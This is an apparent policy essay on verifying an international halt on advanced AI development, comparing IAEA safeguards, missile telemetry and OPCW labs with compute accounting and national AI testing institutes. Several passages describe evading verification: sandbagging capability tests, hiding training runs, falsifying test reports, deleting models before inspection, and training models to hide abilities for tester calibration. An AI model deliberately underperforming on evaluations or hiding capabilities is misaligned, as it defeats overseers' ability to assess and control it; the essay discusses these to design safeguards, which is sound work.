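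Inspectors therefore use other evidence. They put seals on containers and equipment so that nobody can open them unnoticed, and install cameras to record what happens between visits. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 23,000 seals, 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation detectors and other sensors. During inspections, they compare records, weigh containers, take samples and measure radiation. Inspectors also look for known tricks, such as replacing stolen fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another site until the inspection ends.

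None of this would find a facility that the government had never declared. The Additional Protocol, a model text that the IAEA's board approved in 1997, gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. They can look for undeclared material and interview site staff. Analysts compare the government's reports with the inspectors' findings and with outside information. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, credits much of the system's success to this cross-checking. One of the agency's databases collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and other public material twice a day, and analysts review each entry by hand.

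It is still hard to prove that a country is hiding nothing. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA concluded in the early 2020s that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 countries. For another 105 countries, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

### How much material matters, and how soon

The 1972 agreement requires "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It also estimates how long a prepared government would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon, and sets detection goals to match those times for countries where the agency hasn't ruled out undeclared activities.

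| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from other forms | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from other forms | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

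Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share. Inspectors check riskier material more often. Even so, a government with plutonium metal could make weapon parts before the next monthly check, which is one reason the agency also relies on seals and cameras.

### A balance sheet for a data centre

MIRI's draft would let inspectors draw up a similar balance of AI chips. Governments would register the chips in every monitored cluster, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. They would announce any transfer 14 days ahead, and broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

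Suppose a data centre starts the period with 1,000 H100s, receives 200 and ships out 50. Inspectors should find 1,150. If they count 1,134, sixteen are missing. Chips are separate items, like fuel assemblies, so measurement error can't explain the gap.

Sixteen H100s could reach the draft's post-training ceiling of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, before the next register update was due. If 1,600 were missing, whoever had them could complete a banned 10²⁴ FLOP run in about a week. To match their visits to the time a cheat would need, as the IAEA tries to do, inspectors would have to count chips much more often than every 90 days.

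Even if every chip is present, the chips may be doing forbidden work, so inspectors also need a balance for computation. The inspector starts with a site and asks what its chips did, whereas Aguirre's accounting method traces the computation behind one output of a model. Suppose a site has 1,000 H100s for 90 days.

| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (1,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours) | 2,160,000 |
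| Used to serve customers | 1,800,000 |
| Used for an approved training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 139,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 190,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 31,000 |

At 10¹⁵ operations a second, half an H100's peak speed in 8-bit precision, 31,000 chip-hours come to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. That exceeds the post-training ceiling but is only 1.4% of the total. If the accounts were as accurate as those of a plutonium plant, an honest site would show a gap this large about one time in thirteen. To catch a secret run of 10²² FLOP, the smallest that needs approval, inspectors would have to notice a gap of 0.13%, which would require better accuracy than the IAEA expects at an enrichment plant.

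Computation is also harder to check afterwards than plutonium. An inspector who doubts a measurement can weigh the plutonium again, but for computation the inspector has only records, power readings and the option of rerunning some of the work. A large site can also break the rules quickly. In theory, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, so a site of that size needs continuous monitoring as well as periodic accounts.

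### Where the comparison fails

Neither balance involves testing a model, and the IAEA does nothing similar to a capability test. Its inspectors measure material rather than test weapons made from it. Scientists' knowledge of weapons informed the figure of 8 kg, and since then inspectors have only needed to weigh plutonium. The nearest equivalent in a halt agreement is using tests to set a compute limit, which inspectors then enforce by counting.

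The IAEA's 2001 and 2022 glossaries list the same significant quantities for every material, including the 8 kg figure. By contrast, the computation needed for a given AI capability has been falling by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, a limit on computation would have to become about ten billion times lower over the same 21 years. The trend is unlikely to last that long, especially under a research ban, but an AI verifier would still need a permanent testing programme whose results can change the rules, and the IAEA has no such programme.

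A more basic difference is that model weights can be copied. Material accounting can detect a theft of plutonium because less plutonium remains, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so no stocktaking will reveal the theft. Inspectors can therefore apply material accounting to the chips used to train a model but not to the model itself.

Nuclear inspectors also have agreed measurement standards. Laboratories check their instruments against certified reference materials, and the IAEA publishes the accuracy that a competent laboratory should achieve. AI testers have no such standards, and changing only the software nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one set of reasoning problems. Testers could copy part of the nuclear system by building reference models with known, deliberately hidden abilities. Each side's testers would have to find those abilities before anyone relied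 on their results. This would expose a careless team, but it wouldn't show that the team could find an ability nobody had planted.

Another objection is that AI lacks nuclear technology's clear line between civil and military use. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that power stations can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel), and argues that neither has a peaceful purpose. The line is less clear than that, because some countries reprocess used fuel to make new fuel for power stations. But a power company can do without reprocessing, whereas the chips that serve a chatbot may be the same ones that trained it. A compute threshold draws an artificial line between permitted and forbidden work, which inspectors have to enforce inside ordinary data centres.

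Military secrecy limits inspection in both fields. The 1972 agreement lets a government remove material from safeguards for permitted military uses, such as submarine reactors, without giving the IAEA classified information. MIRI's draft similarly allows less intrusive checks at sensitive data centres. Governments would probably refuse to sign without such a clause, but they would also be most likely to hide forbidden AI work in a military data centre.

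### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order, while Iraq ran a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at the same research complex they were visiting. The inspectors learned the programme's extent only after the war. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, writes that the crises in Iraq, North Korea and Iran drew attention to the agency's weakness at finding undeclared facilities, but maintains that material accounting remains relevant.

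The lesson from Iraq is that AI inspectors should have access to places as well as declared equipment. Inspectors who count every chip in one hall should also be able to enter the next building and find out what its power is used for. MIRI's draft would help by requiring governments to keep AI chips apart from most other computers, leaving fewer innocent explanations for a busy server room.

North Korea shows how much inspectors can learn from a false declaration. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. IAEA scientists analysed samples from the site and concluded that the country had separated plutonium several times. Intelligence from member states pointed to undeclared waste sites, and the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

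An AI verifier could look for the same sort of contradiction. If a model is much more capable than its declared code, data and computation can explain, the declaration is probably false, even if inspectors don't know where the undeclared work took place. Capability tests would be useful because a surprisingly high score is evidence about how a model was developed, even if the score is below any legal threshold.

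The 1972 agreement also offers a useful way to deal with a government that refuses access. The IAEA's board can report a country to the UN if inspectors can't verify that nothing is missing, even if they haven't found any diverted plutonium. A halt agreement could treat a blocked capability test the same way, so that a developer would gain nothing by refusing to hand over a checkpoint or delaying the test until it was useless.

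*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts how Iranian whistleblowers first revealed their country's secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s. IAEA inspectors then investigated, found violations and reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Sanctions led to negotiations and a deal that took effect in 2016. Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections under the deal, but the United States withdrew from it two years later.

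Scher and colleagues note that nothing in the IAEA's rules protects an informant whose own government retaliates. Their draft adds legal protection and asylum for informants and their families. An AI verifier would need these protections even more than the IAEA does, because a few people can hide a copied model much more easily than they could hide an enrichment plant.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 even though, as Brundage observes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings. Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched. They were less able to determine whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and the American and Israeli governments reportedly disagreed about that. Brundage expects a similar "last mile" problem with AI. An inspector may know where the ten largest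 data centres are but not whether a company has switched off a safety feature because it was slowing down automated research.

The Iran deal aimed to keep the country's breakout time at about a year. Brundage warns that breakout times for AI might be hours or less, though nobody knows. For a banned training run at a very large site, the earlier calculation gives less than three hours. In such a case, the parties to a halt agreement can't wait for a Security Council debate before responding. They would have to agree beforehand that inspectors could switch off the chips or cut the connections between them, and decide afterwards who was right.

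### Missile tests and surprise inspections

Cold War arms control is a closer precedent for testing a rival's technology. Under START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, each side gave the other almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights. Engineers could use this telemetry to check whether a missile's performance complied with the treaty. Each side also had to supply the playback equipment and explain the data format so the other could interpret the recordings.

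Scher and colleagues cite missile telemetry as a precedent for checking how a country uses its chips, but it is also relevant to capability tests. The country that owned the missile ran the test, kept the missile, and gave its rival the raw data rather than a pass-or-fail result. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to share the full records of their tests and the software needed to repeat the analysis.

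Capability evaluations are vulnerable to sandbagging, because a developer loses nothing by making its model deliberately fail an inspector's test. A country that deliberately flies a missile badly loses information it needs about whether the missile works. Telemetry was good evidence partly because it came from tests that countries needed for their own purposes. An AI verifier should therefore ask for the results that developers use in their own decisions, such as the scores that led them to continue a training run or choose one checkpoint over another. A company could falsify those too, but it would have to keep a second set of records for its own engineers, each of whom would be a potential whistleblower.

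START I and the IAEA also handle secrets in opposite ways. Under the 1972 agreement, the IAEA may not pass what it learns about a country to other governments, apart from limited reports to its board. Under START I, each side saw the other's data directly. MIRI's November draft follows START I by giving the United States and China everything the technical body receives. This is better for mutual trust but riskier than sharing missile telemetry, because a government that receives a model's weights can run the model, while telemetry isn't enough to build the missile.

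For undeclared sites, Scher and colleagues borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. Inspectors can arrive with about 12 hours' notice, by Wasil's account. Under the convention, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it. MIRI's draft reverses this default by requiring every council member to agree to an inspection. It also caps inspections at 20 per country per year, and the inspected country must approve the inspectors.

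No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so its stronger rule has had less effect than it might seem. Openly accusing another country creates political problems for the accusing government, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses that government. Routine inspections avoid these problems because they require no accusation. For the same reason, some surprise visits under a halt agreement could be chosen at random.

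Challenge inspections would also find some kinds of evidence better than others. Traces of chemicals or uranium can survive a hurried clean-up. Removing thousands of chips in the 24 hours that MIRI's draft allows would be difficult, especially as officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles. But staff could delete or encrypt a model in minutes, so inspectors might find an illegal data centre but no model they could test.

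### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman and UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Critics responded quickly, including Afina and Lewis (2023), who argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the two fields are very different.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, thought people had criticized the idea before anyone had worked it out in detail, so he tried to do that in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The paper describes an agency that would write safety standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. A separate agreement would allow only countries that met the agency's standards to import the most advanced chips. This copies the nuclear bargain, in which governments accept inspections in return for help with peaceful nuclear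 technology.

Belfield answers three objections. The first is that governments don't agree about the danger. He replies that they already share many security concerns, and that capability tests can supply better evidence. The second is that AI is intangible software. He replies that training it is a physical process that needs enormous data centres. Many steps in the chip supply chain also depend on one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The third is that the IAEA has failed, which he rejects because most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations.

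Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue the opposite in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. They think chips don't qualify because smugglers already move them, Chinese companies may learn to make equally good ones, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. They also argue that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They would rely on standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications.

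The last argument is weaker against a halt than against general AI regulation. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they consider the concept unproven. A halt agreement is meant to prevent that outcome, and an aviation-style standard for safe products would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Their point about chips is stronger. Belfield himself says his argument would weaken if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to train models across many sites.

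The two sides also have different sizes of project in mind. Belfield wants to supervise the largest training runs, then about 10²⁶ FLOP, and expects future ones to use as much electricity as a city. Satellites can find sites that large. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower, and 1,000 H100s could reach it in about twelve days. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000. The supply chain still makes new chips easier to track than Horowitz and Kahn suggest, but it doesn't help inspectors find existing chips that people have hidden.

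Krawec compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI counterparts, without arguing for or against an agency. A public database of AI news, research and chip shipments looks highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by companies is the next most feasible. A compulsory hardware inventory, the counterpart of the stock lists that nuclear accounting depends on, rates low because no organisation has the power to demand it. This obstacle is political, and a halt agreement would remove it by creating that power.

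Even a technically sound agency could lose support if countries thought it unfair. *Who watches the watchers?*, a study of 128 arms-control agreements, finds that the power to monitor and the burden of compliance tend to grow together, while the power to contest findings lags behind. It warns that an IAEA for AI could burden poorer countries without giving them authority. Under MIRI's draft, most inspections would probably take place in the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, but other governments would have no vote on the initial council.

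The United States and China also give the IAEA much less access than most countries do. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, they choose which facilities to offer for inspection. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's conclusion for them covered only material in selected facilities, and they may withdraw that material. China wasn't a party to START I either. Both countries accept international inspections of their chemical industries under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which makes that treaty the better precedent for sending foreign inspectors into American and Chinese companies.

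## Whether national AI institutes could supply an international verifier

An international verifier, the body that judges whether countries comply with a halt agreement, would need people who know how to test advanced AI. National AI institutes already employ such people, and borrowing them would save years of recruitment. But each institute belongs to a government that might itself be accused of cheating.

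### The institutes in late 2026

The British government founded AISI in November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release. They add that it has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on companies' goodwill. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists this missing power among the gaps in British policy. Funding is less of a problem, since HM Treasury promises the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

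The American institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has no permanent leader. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Companies give it access voluntarily. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June, a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill that would establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

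The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the Western institutes. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information about a general-purpose model and test the model. The European Commission, which includes the office, can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. They cover models on the European market, so a company could stay outside them by keeping a model for its own researchers. Inspectors under a halt agreement would most want to see these internal models.

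Japan's institute is part of a public agency for information technology, and Singapore's is based at Nanyang Technological University. Neither can force a company to hand over a model.

China's nearest counterpart to AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts launched in February 2025. It brings together universities, laboratories and state research bodies and speaks for them abroad, but it is not a single testing laboratory. Chinese regulators have more power. Since 2023 they have required companies to assess the security of many public chatbots before release, though much of that assessment concerns what the chatbots say about politics.

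| Body | What it is | Resources | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Voluntary |
| US center (CAISSI) | Part of the Commerce Department | $10 million a year | Voluntary |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | About 125 staff in 2025, many with other duties | Compulsory for models on the EU market |
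| Japan AI Safety Institute | Part of a public agency | About 30 staff in 2025 | Voluntary |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | University research centre | University researchers | Voluntary |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Coalition of research bodies | Its members' staff | Through its members; regulators have separate powers |

### A network without China

Most of these bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments launched it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

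The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. It has taken part in the larger AI summits, but Belfield observed in 2024 that the summits ran on two tracks, with a smaller one for American allies.

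The network's members can still test Chinese models that have public weights. The AI Security Institute has measured the hacking ability of two, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. This approach doesn't work for a model that a Chinese company keeps secret, and China would have little reason to accept the verdict of a network it doesn't belong to.

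### Whether two institutes would get the same score

A verifier needs reproducible results. If American testers score a model at 62% and British testers at 45%, governments will cite whichever score they prefer.

The network has run joint tests since its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with public weights, on academic knowledge, several languages and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. The organisers' main lesson was that small differences in method and the techniques engineers use to make a model run faster could both change the results.

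Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025 to test whether safeguards work equally well in ten languages. Testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two public models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. They checked whether the models would help with violent crime, non-violent crime, or breaches of privacy or intellectual property, and whether they were vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. Human reviewers and an AI judge sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was harmful, so two institutes could collect identical answers and still report different scores.

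In July 2025 the members moved on to testing AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The participants were mostly studying how to run such tests rather than what the models could do.

These exercises don't show that separate institutes would get the same score for a dangerous capability. None of them had rival teams choose their own prompts and tools, test the same model independently and then compare results. The American and British institutes came closer to this in late 2024, when both tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. But each institute mostly used its own tasks, so a difference between their scores could have come from the tasks.

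Some disagreement between institutes is unavoidable, even if they are equally careful. In the earlier hypothetical test, a model attempts 50 tasks four times each and succeeds 62% of the time. If two institutes ran the same tasks, chance alone could put their scores up to about 10 points apart. If each wrote its own 50 tasks of the same kind, the gap could reach about 20 points. With a legal threshold of 50%, one institute could easily report a breach and the other a pass.

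The network completed its first guidance on good practice in 2026. It covers how to draw out a model's best performance and how to make tests comparable, including the settings for running a model and the criteria for scoring answers. The members plan to address agents next, which matter most for a halt agreement because automating AI research and breaking into networks both require long chains of actions.

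### Accepting national results

The cheapest arrangement would be for each institute to test the models in its own country and send the results to the verifier. Nuclear safeguards also start from each government's own records of its nuclear material.

The IAEA checks those accounts, but under its 1972 model agreement inspectors must make full use of them and avoid duplicating the country's work. The agreement also lets the agency adjust how often it inspects based on how good the national system is. One criterion is whether the operators of nuclear plants are functionally independent of the officials who keep the accounts.

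An AI verifier could apply the same test. It would check an institute more often if the institute's staff came from the company it was examining, or if its budget depended on that company.

Accepting national results without checking them would be reasonable for tracking algorithmic progress but a poor way to decide whether a particular country had broken the agreement.

### Spot checks

A safer arrangement is for the verifier to accept most national results and repeat some of the tests. Suppose an institute reports on 100 models a year and the verifier retests 20 at random. If the institute had falsified five reports, the verifier would pick at least one of them 68% of the time. If it had falsified only one, the chance would be 20%, and one false report may be all a cheating government needs. The verifier should retest every model close to the legal limit and a random sample of the rest.

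Nuclear inspection in Western Europe raised a similar problem. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear community founded in 1957, check civil nuclear material in its member countries. When governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that relying on Euratom would let Western Europe inspect itself. Under an agreement signed in 1973, the IAEA uses Euratom's accounts and inspections but also verifies them and reaches its own conclusions.

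China could object to the institute network as the Soviet Union objected to Euratom inspecting its own members, since most of the network's members are American allies. The Euratom dispute was settled by having the International Atomic Energy Agency verify Euratom's findings. A similar arrangement would let the institutes keep doing most of the testing, provided the international verifier had enough skilled staff to repeat the most important tests.

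Argentina and Brazil offer a closer parallel, because they were rivals. In the 1980s, both had nuclear facilities outside international inspection. In 1991 they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), through which inspectors from each country check the other's facilities. The IAEA also inspects both countries, often alongside ABACC and with shared equipment, but draws its own conclusions.

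Under this system, the people with the strongest motive to find cheating do much of the inspecting. In an AI version, American and Chinese testers would each examine the other country's models, and the verifier would repeat some of their work.

But relations between Argentina and Brazil had already improved before they set up the agency. Their presidents toured each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. Neither country had a nuclear weapon to protect, and inspectors can count uranium without learning how the enrichment equipment works. An AI tester, however, may need a copy of the company's model, its most valuable asset, or at least the ability to run it for days.

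### Laboratories under the verifier's direction

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, uses national laboratories to analyse samples but runs the investigations itself. Its inspectors take the samples and send portions to laboratories it has certified in different countries, known as designated laboratories. The laboratories aren't told where the samples came from. The OPCW also sends them controls it has prepared, which contain either nothing suspicious or a chemical it has added. These controls let it detect when a laboratory misses a planted chemical or reports one that isn't there.

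To gain this status, a laboratory must do well in three consecutive proficiency tests and then keep taking them to stay on the list. In each test, staff have about two weeks to identify the relevant chemicals in unfamiliar samples, and a false positive means failure. Laboratories run by the American and Chinese armed forces have held the status, so both countries have some experience of letting their scientists work under an international body's rules.

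After Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England in 2018, Britain's military laboratory at Porton Down identified the poison as a nerve agent. Although Porton Down was itself an OPCW-designated laboratory, OPCW inspectors collected fresh samples and sent them to designated laboratories, which confirmed the British finding. Russia's foreign minister then announced that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical. The OPCW explained that this chemical came from a control sample it had included to check the laboratory's work. The controls protected the result, but Russia was able to misrepresent them once word of them got out.

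Giving several teams the same thing to test would be easier with AI than with chemicals. Chemists have to divide a small sample, whereas a model can be copied exactly, so any number of teams could test it. A joint test site could let them do so without taking copies away.

Hiding a model's origin from testers would be harder than hiding a chemical sample's, because a model has a recognisable style and might name its developer. American testers would probably know an American model after a few questions. The verifier could give testers modified versions and mix in decoys, which would make it risky for them to be lenient towards any particular model, but it couldn't guarantee that they wouldn't recognise one.

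A chemical sample either contains a nerve agent or doesn't, and an experienced laboratory can usually tell which. But two competent AI teams may disagree about what a model can do because one of them found a better way to prompt it. In that case, the verifier should use the higher score instead of averaging the two.

Of these arrangements, borrowing the institutes' laboratories would suit a halt agreement best. The verifier would choose the models, set the minimum testing effort and keep the records, while the institutes would supply people and computers. The verifier would still need a strong technical staff of its own to prepare the controls and recognise poor work.

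### Belfield's route from testing to inspection

Belfield sets out a gradual way to build an international AI agency from the institutes, in five phases.

The institutes would begin by testing a generation of leading models in 2025. They would share the results confidentially with one another and probably publish most of them. Belfield saw this as a trial of the institutes themselves, since governments and companies would learn whether the tests were useful.

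To develop the network, the institutes would then need secure ways to share data, such as a model's dangerous answers, and warnings that a company was about to start a training run. They could specialise, with one concentrating on biology and another on the internal workings of models. If they all agreed on how to test a certain ability and used that method at home, it would become an international standard in practice.

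Governments would use the AI summits to agree on risk thresholds and on what should happen when a model reaches one. Belfield suggests a permanent secretariat so that the work does not restart with every new host.

Monitoring would follow, starting with light checks on whether companies had published the safety policies they had promised. Officials would also compare what the companies wrote with what the institutes found. Later, remote checks could show how a data centre was using its chips without revealing the content of the work.

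Trial inspections of data centres come last and would cover only the largest sites, where an inspector might check a few randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. Belfield limits their scope because companies fear exposing trade secrets. The American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for the same reason.

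By late 2026, governments had taken only the first steps on this route. The institutes had tested several generations of models, and the network had written its first guidance. But governments had not agreed on thresholds that trigger consequences, and the Paris Call of November 2026 included none. The network's new name also describes a measurement body rather than an inspectorate.

Belfield thought the route might take years or decades, noting that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency was founded. He also expected a new generation of leading models only every one or two years, which would have kept the testing manageable. OpenAI has recently released a new generation every five or six months. At that rate, it would release about 26 generations in the thirteen years an agency might take to mature.

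Belfield's agency would also be poorly suited to a halt. Because it would promote AI, its officials would have an awkward job if they had to forbid the most advanced training runs. He considers an agency made up of American allies more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger over chip export controls and Western fears of espionage. An agency without China might run good tests, but it could not verify that China had stopped.

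His phases are still useful as a list of tasks. A halt agreement would need shared methods, secure data exchange and trial inspections, and governments could work on all three at once instead of in sequence.

### How MIRI's draft would use national testers

MIRI's draft doesn't depend on national AI institutes, because its technical body does its own testing and the United States and China each check compliance separately. Each government would rely on its own experts without having to trust the other's.

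The technical body in this design could still recruit staff from the institutes, and the American and Chinese institutes could carry out the national checks. The draft's approach does not need a neutral laboratory as long as the two sides agree.

The draft offers no scientific way to settle a disagreement between American and Chinese testers. Suppose the American testers found that a Chinese model could do much of an AI researcher's work, and the Chinese testers found that it couldn't. China could then veto a response. A third country's laboratory could repeat the test from the American records. If it got the same result, China would still have its veto but would find it harder to use.

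The draft also assumes that both countries can do this work. On its current budget, the American institute could pay perhaps 40 people at $250,000 each, including overheads, with nothing left for computers.

### Testers who answer to governments

The most detailed form of the independence objection concerns China. A critique of A Narrow Path argues that the plan relies on regulators who are free from political pressure, which China's political system rarely allows. Central government, local officials and favoured companies can all put pressure on a regulator. The regulator might at first overlook an under-reported training run or a deliberately weak test, and eventually shield a laboratory that was approaching superintelligence.

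In one precedent from the mid-2010s, local governments in the provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling air-quality monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, bypassing the local authorities. A province that had attracted a leading AI company might behave the same way, even if the national government wanted to comply.

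Similar doubts apply to the United States. The American center's director, hired in April 2026, lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a report that officials told the center to stop publishing its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it.

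The center doesn't claim to be neutral in international work either. In February 2026, NIST wrote that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. This is normal for a government agency, but China could quote the statement whenever an American test went against a Chinese company.

Britain's institute has more money and a better publishing record, but it is part of the government. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The package that gave AISI its extra £120 million also included a biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in model credits. Ministers therefore have reason to stay on good terms with companies that AISI tests.

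Outsiders can find out about these pressures on the American and British institutes. Journalists reported the changes at the American center, Congress asked why it had stopped publishing, and a parliamentary committee criticised the gaps in British law. A Chinese regulator faces much less scrutiny of this kind. But publicity did not restore the American reports, so it is weak protection for an agreement that might need an answer within days.

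The critique of A Narrow Path recommends designing national institutes for competence and verifiability instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry already works roughly this way. Its nuclear authorities sit within ministries that the Communist Party controls, and the IAEA inspects some facilities alongside them. The same advice suits the United States. A verifier that controls the samples, repeats important tests and talks to staff in private can use an institute without assuming it is free from political pressure.

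### Access and secrets

The institutes' reliance on voluntary access is a serious weakness today, but a halt agreement could remove it. Member governments would have to pass laws requiring developers to admit testers, and the EU has shown that a legislature can write such a law. The institutes' lack of experience with uncooperative developers is harder to fix.

The institutes also have to decide how much to reveal about dangerous test results. In an essay for the network, Canada's institute favours being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold hazardous datasets and details of jailbreaks. This works among allies, who mostly take one another's word for what is withheld, but a country accused of breaking a treaty would be denied the evidence against it.

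A verifier could limit the problem by sharing the dangerous details with only a few testers from each side. They would repeat the attack at a joint site and confirm that it worked, and their governments would learn what the model had done but not the prompt. The testers would still remember the details when they went home, and some institutes work closely with intelligence agencies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed AISI's hardest hacking test, is part of an intelligence agency. Each side would want the right to reject individual testers, and would have to accept that its own might be rejected.

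### Testing by a rival

Cross-testing best addresses the fear that a government will clear its own laboratories of violations. If Chinese testers examine American models, nobody has to rely on American officials to report an American breach.

Having each country's institute test the other's models would replace one bias with another, because a country gains when its rival's company has to stop. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it as evidence that American AI dominates. The scores may well have been right, but China would hardly accept an institute as a neutral judge when its findings are announced that way. Under a halt agreement, the center would instead be tempted to make Chinese models look more dangerous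 than they are.

However, exaggerated ability is easier to expose than hidden ability. If American testers report that a Chinese model broke into a secure network, they can hand over the complete record of what the model did, and a team from Singapore can repeat the test. The model should succeed again within a few attempts unless the Americans helped it or the task had a flaw.

The verifier could therefore treat results differently depending on who produced them. It would accept a rival's finding of a prohibited capability once an institute in a third country had reproduced it. If the developer's own country reported finding no such capability, the verifier would give that result little weight until the rival had also searched and found nothing. This would put a lot of work on third countries, few of which have institutes that could do it. Singapore's would be a natural choice, but it would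 need many more people.

Governments could try this system before they agree on a halt, using models whose weights are already public. A neutral team could prepare five versions of an open model, train two of them to hide an ability, and send all five under code names to the American, British and Chinese testers. Testers who guessed would pick the right pair one time in ten. If they had to pass three such tests in a row, as the OPCW requires of its laboratories, they would succeed by guessing one time in a thousand. No company would have to reveal a secret, and the exercise would give Chinese testers a reason to work with the network, which they have never joined.
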